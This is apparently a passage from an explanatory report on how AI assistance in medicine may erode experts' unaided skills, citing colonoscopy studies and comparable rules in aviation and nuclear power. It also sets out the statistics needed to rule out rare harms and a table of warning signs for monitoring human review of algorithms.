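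If a system like this stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it receives no new answers and can't detect when the radiologist has recovered, so it needs to keep sending an occasional case. The hospital should also keep the record of right and wrong answers out of staff appraisals, since radiologists who fear for their jobs have good reason to resist the system.

### Unaided detection in Polish colonoscopies

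The best-known evidence of a longer-lasting decline comes from Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced detection software that came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

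The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the fall, and much else changed that winter. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long each examination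 took.

The fall was also largest at the centre that started with the highest detection rate, 39.7%. That rate may have been partly luck, in which case it would have dropped anyway.

Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) add that the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. It was almost the same in both periods, which is some evidence against the idea that the endoscopists had lost skill. But the figures imply only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, so the study could easily have missed a real decline.

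With the software on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either their skill had declined so much that the software could not make up for it, or the patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit, because their unaided comparison groups had already got worse. The hospital in the invented example made the same error when it compared 83% with 76%.

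Even if the software was responsible, the endoscopists may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on such software become less motivated and focused without it. If so, a reminder might restore their concentration without the practice needed to rebuild lost skill.

### Later studies, and practice that might prevent the loss

A larger Norwegian study did not find a lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

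| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the odds of finding such a polyp afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. A drop as large as the 31% fall in the odds in Poland looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different things. The less experienced group had practised for another 17 months by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

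Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days. If so, the decline may fade once endoscopists stop using the software altogether. A hospital that keeps the software would still face the decline when the software occasionally fails.

Randomised experiments show that AI assistance can reduce later performance without it, but they involve ordinary people and simple tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had online participants practise fractions for about 15 minutes, with or without a chatbot that had the answers. In the second experiment, participants who had used the chatbot then solved 71% of the problems without it, compared with 77% for the others. The loss was concentrated among those who had asked for answers rather than hints,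 but they chose to do so and may have differed in other ways. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores while using AI overstated how well they later did alone. A hospital therefore can't use physicians' assisted results to check how skilled they are without assistance.

Feedback may change how people use the help. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) told some of 704 online participants how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would request a complete answer, and their unaided scores improved. Giving participants more points for working without help made no detectable difference.

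Evidence on training physicians is scarcer. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with the software got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists and used old records. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reviews five randomised trials and calls the effect of AI assistance on later unaided performance the priority for research.

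Some industries require practice without waiting for such evidence. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe the American rules. To fly a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in it within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Recent practice does seem to matter. In a study of 126 airline pilots, it predicted manual flying skill better than total experience did.

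Gan and Gan also show why an organisation may let experts' skills decline without anyone being careless. The better an automated checker is, the less an expert adds while the checker works, so the less the organisation gains from keeping experts in practice. In their model, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%.

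Retraining staff after a failure comes too late to help with the first cases. If staff lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, they need to start with 37% more capability than the minimum. Regular sessions without the algorithm would give them practice and show whether their skills are declining. Nobody has yet established how many sessions a radiologist or endoscopist needs.

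### How many cases rare harms require

A trial that is large enough to measure accuracy may be far too small to detect a rare disaster. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. An organisation that has seen no harm therefore needs about

n = 3 / p

cases to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 cases. A single harmful event raises the requirement to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

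Showing that one arrangement is safer than another takes even more cases. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2 harms per 10,000 cases to 1, a trial would need about 235,000 cases in each group.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires data on nearly 100 deaths.

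Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are still just short of the first figure, which applies only if nobody dies. Researchers therefore have to rely mainly on injuries and less serious crashes, which happen often enough to measure. Their rates are useful if they rise and fall with the rate of deaths, but a car could avoid many minor collisions and still have a rare, deadly fault.

Software updates make the problem worse, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A hospital that handles 5,000 cases a quarter and updates its software quarterly will never collect 30,000 cases on one version. It can pool results with other hospitals that use the same version, and it can try each update on a small share of cases first. It should not describe a few thousand cases without harm as proof that a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases is absent.

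### Warning signs and responses

Once an arrangement is in use, the organisation can watch for signs of trouble before a disaster happens. It should decide beforehand what result will trigger a response and who has the authority to act.

| Warning sign | Possible causes | What to check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides are close to zero | The algorithm is almost always right, or experts approve its output without looking | Whether experts catch planted errors | Redesign the review if they miss them. If they catch them but real cases contain hardly any, consider automating more |
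| Overrides do worse than the algorithm would have | Experts see exceptions that aren't real | Outcomes for each reason that experts give | Accept only the reasons that hold up, or automate those cases |
| Experts miss planted errors | They rely too much on the advice, or have lost skill | Whether they catch similar errors without the advice | Redesign the advice if they do. Otherwise retrain them |
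| One group of people suffers more errors | The algorithm predicts the wrong outcome, or experts override it unevenly | Errors and overrides for each group, before and after expert review | Correct the algorithm or restrict overrides, and return the affected cases to experts if they do better |

A planted error is a case with a known answer and deliberately wrong advice. A hospital can use old images so that no patient is at risk. It also has to include cases with correct advice, because a radiologist who objects to everything would catch every planted error. In the model by Gan and Gan, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises detection during a failure from 21.5% to 50.6% without any gain in skill.

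Small samples can mislead here too. If radiologists catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could be between about 67% and 89%. If 10 of 40 overrides were right, the true share is probably between 14% and 40%, and the hospital can conclude that most overrides make things worse. If 4 of 10 were right, the range is 17% to 69%, so the hospital should wait for more overrides before drawing a conclusion.

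When an algorithm starts to fail, returning its cases to experts works only if they can still do the work. An organisation that has automated a kind of case for years should test its experts on such cases before returning them. If their skill has faded, they will need supervised practice, as the reactor operators do, and the organisation may have to take on fewer cases until they are ready.
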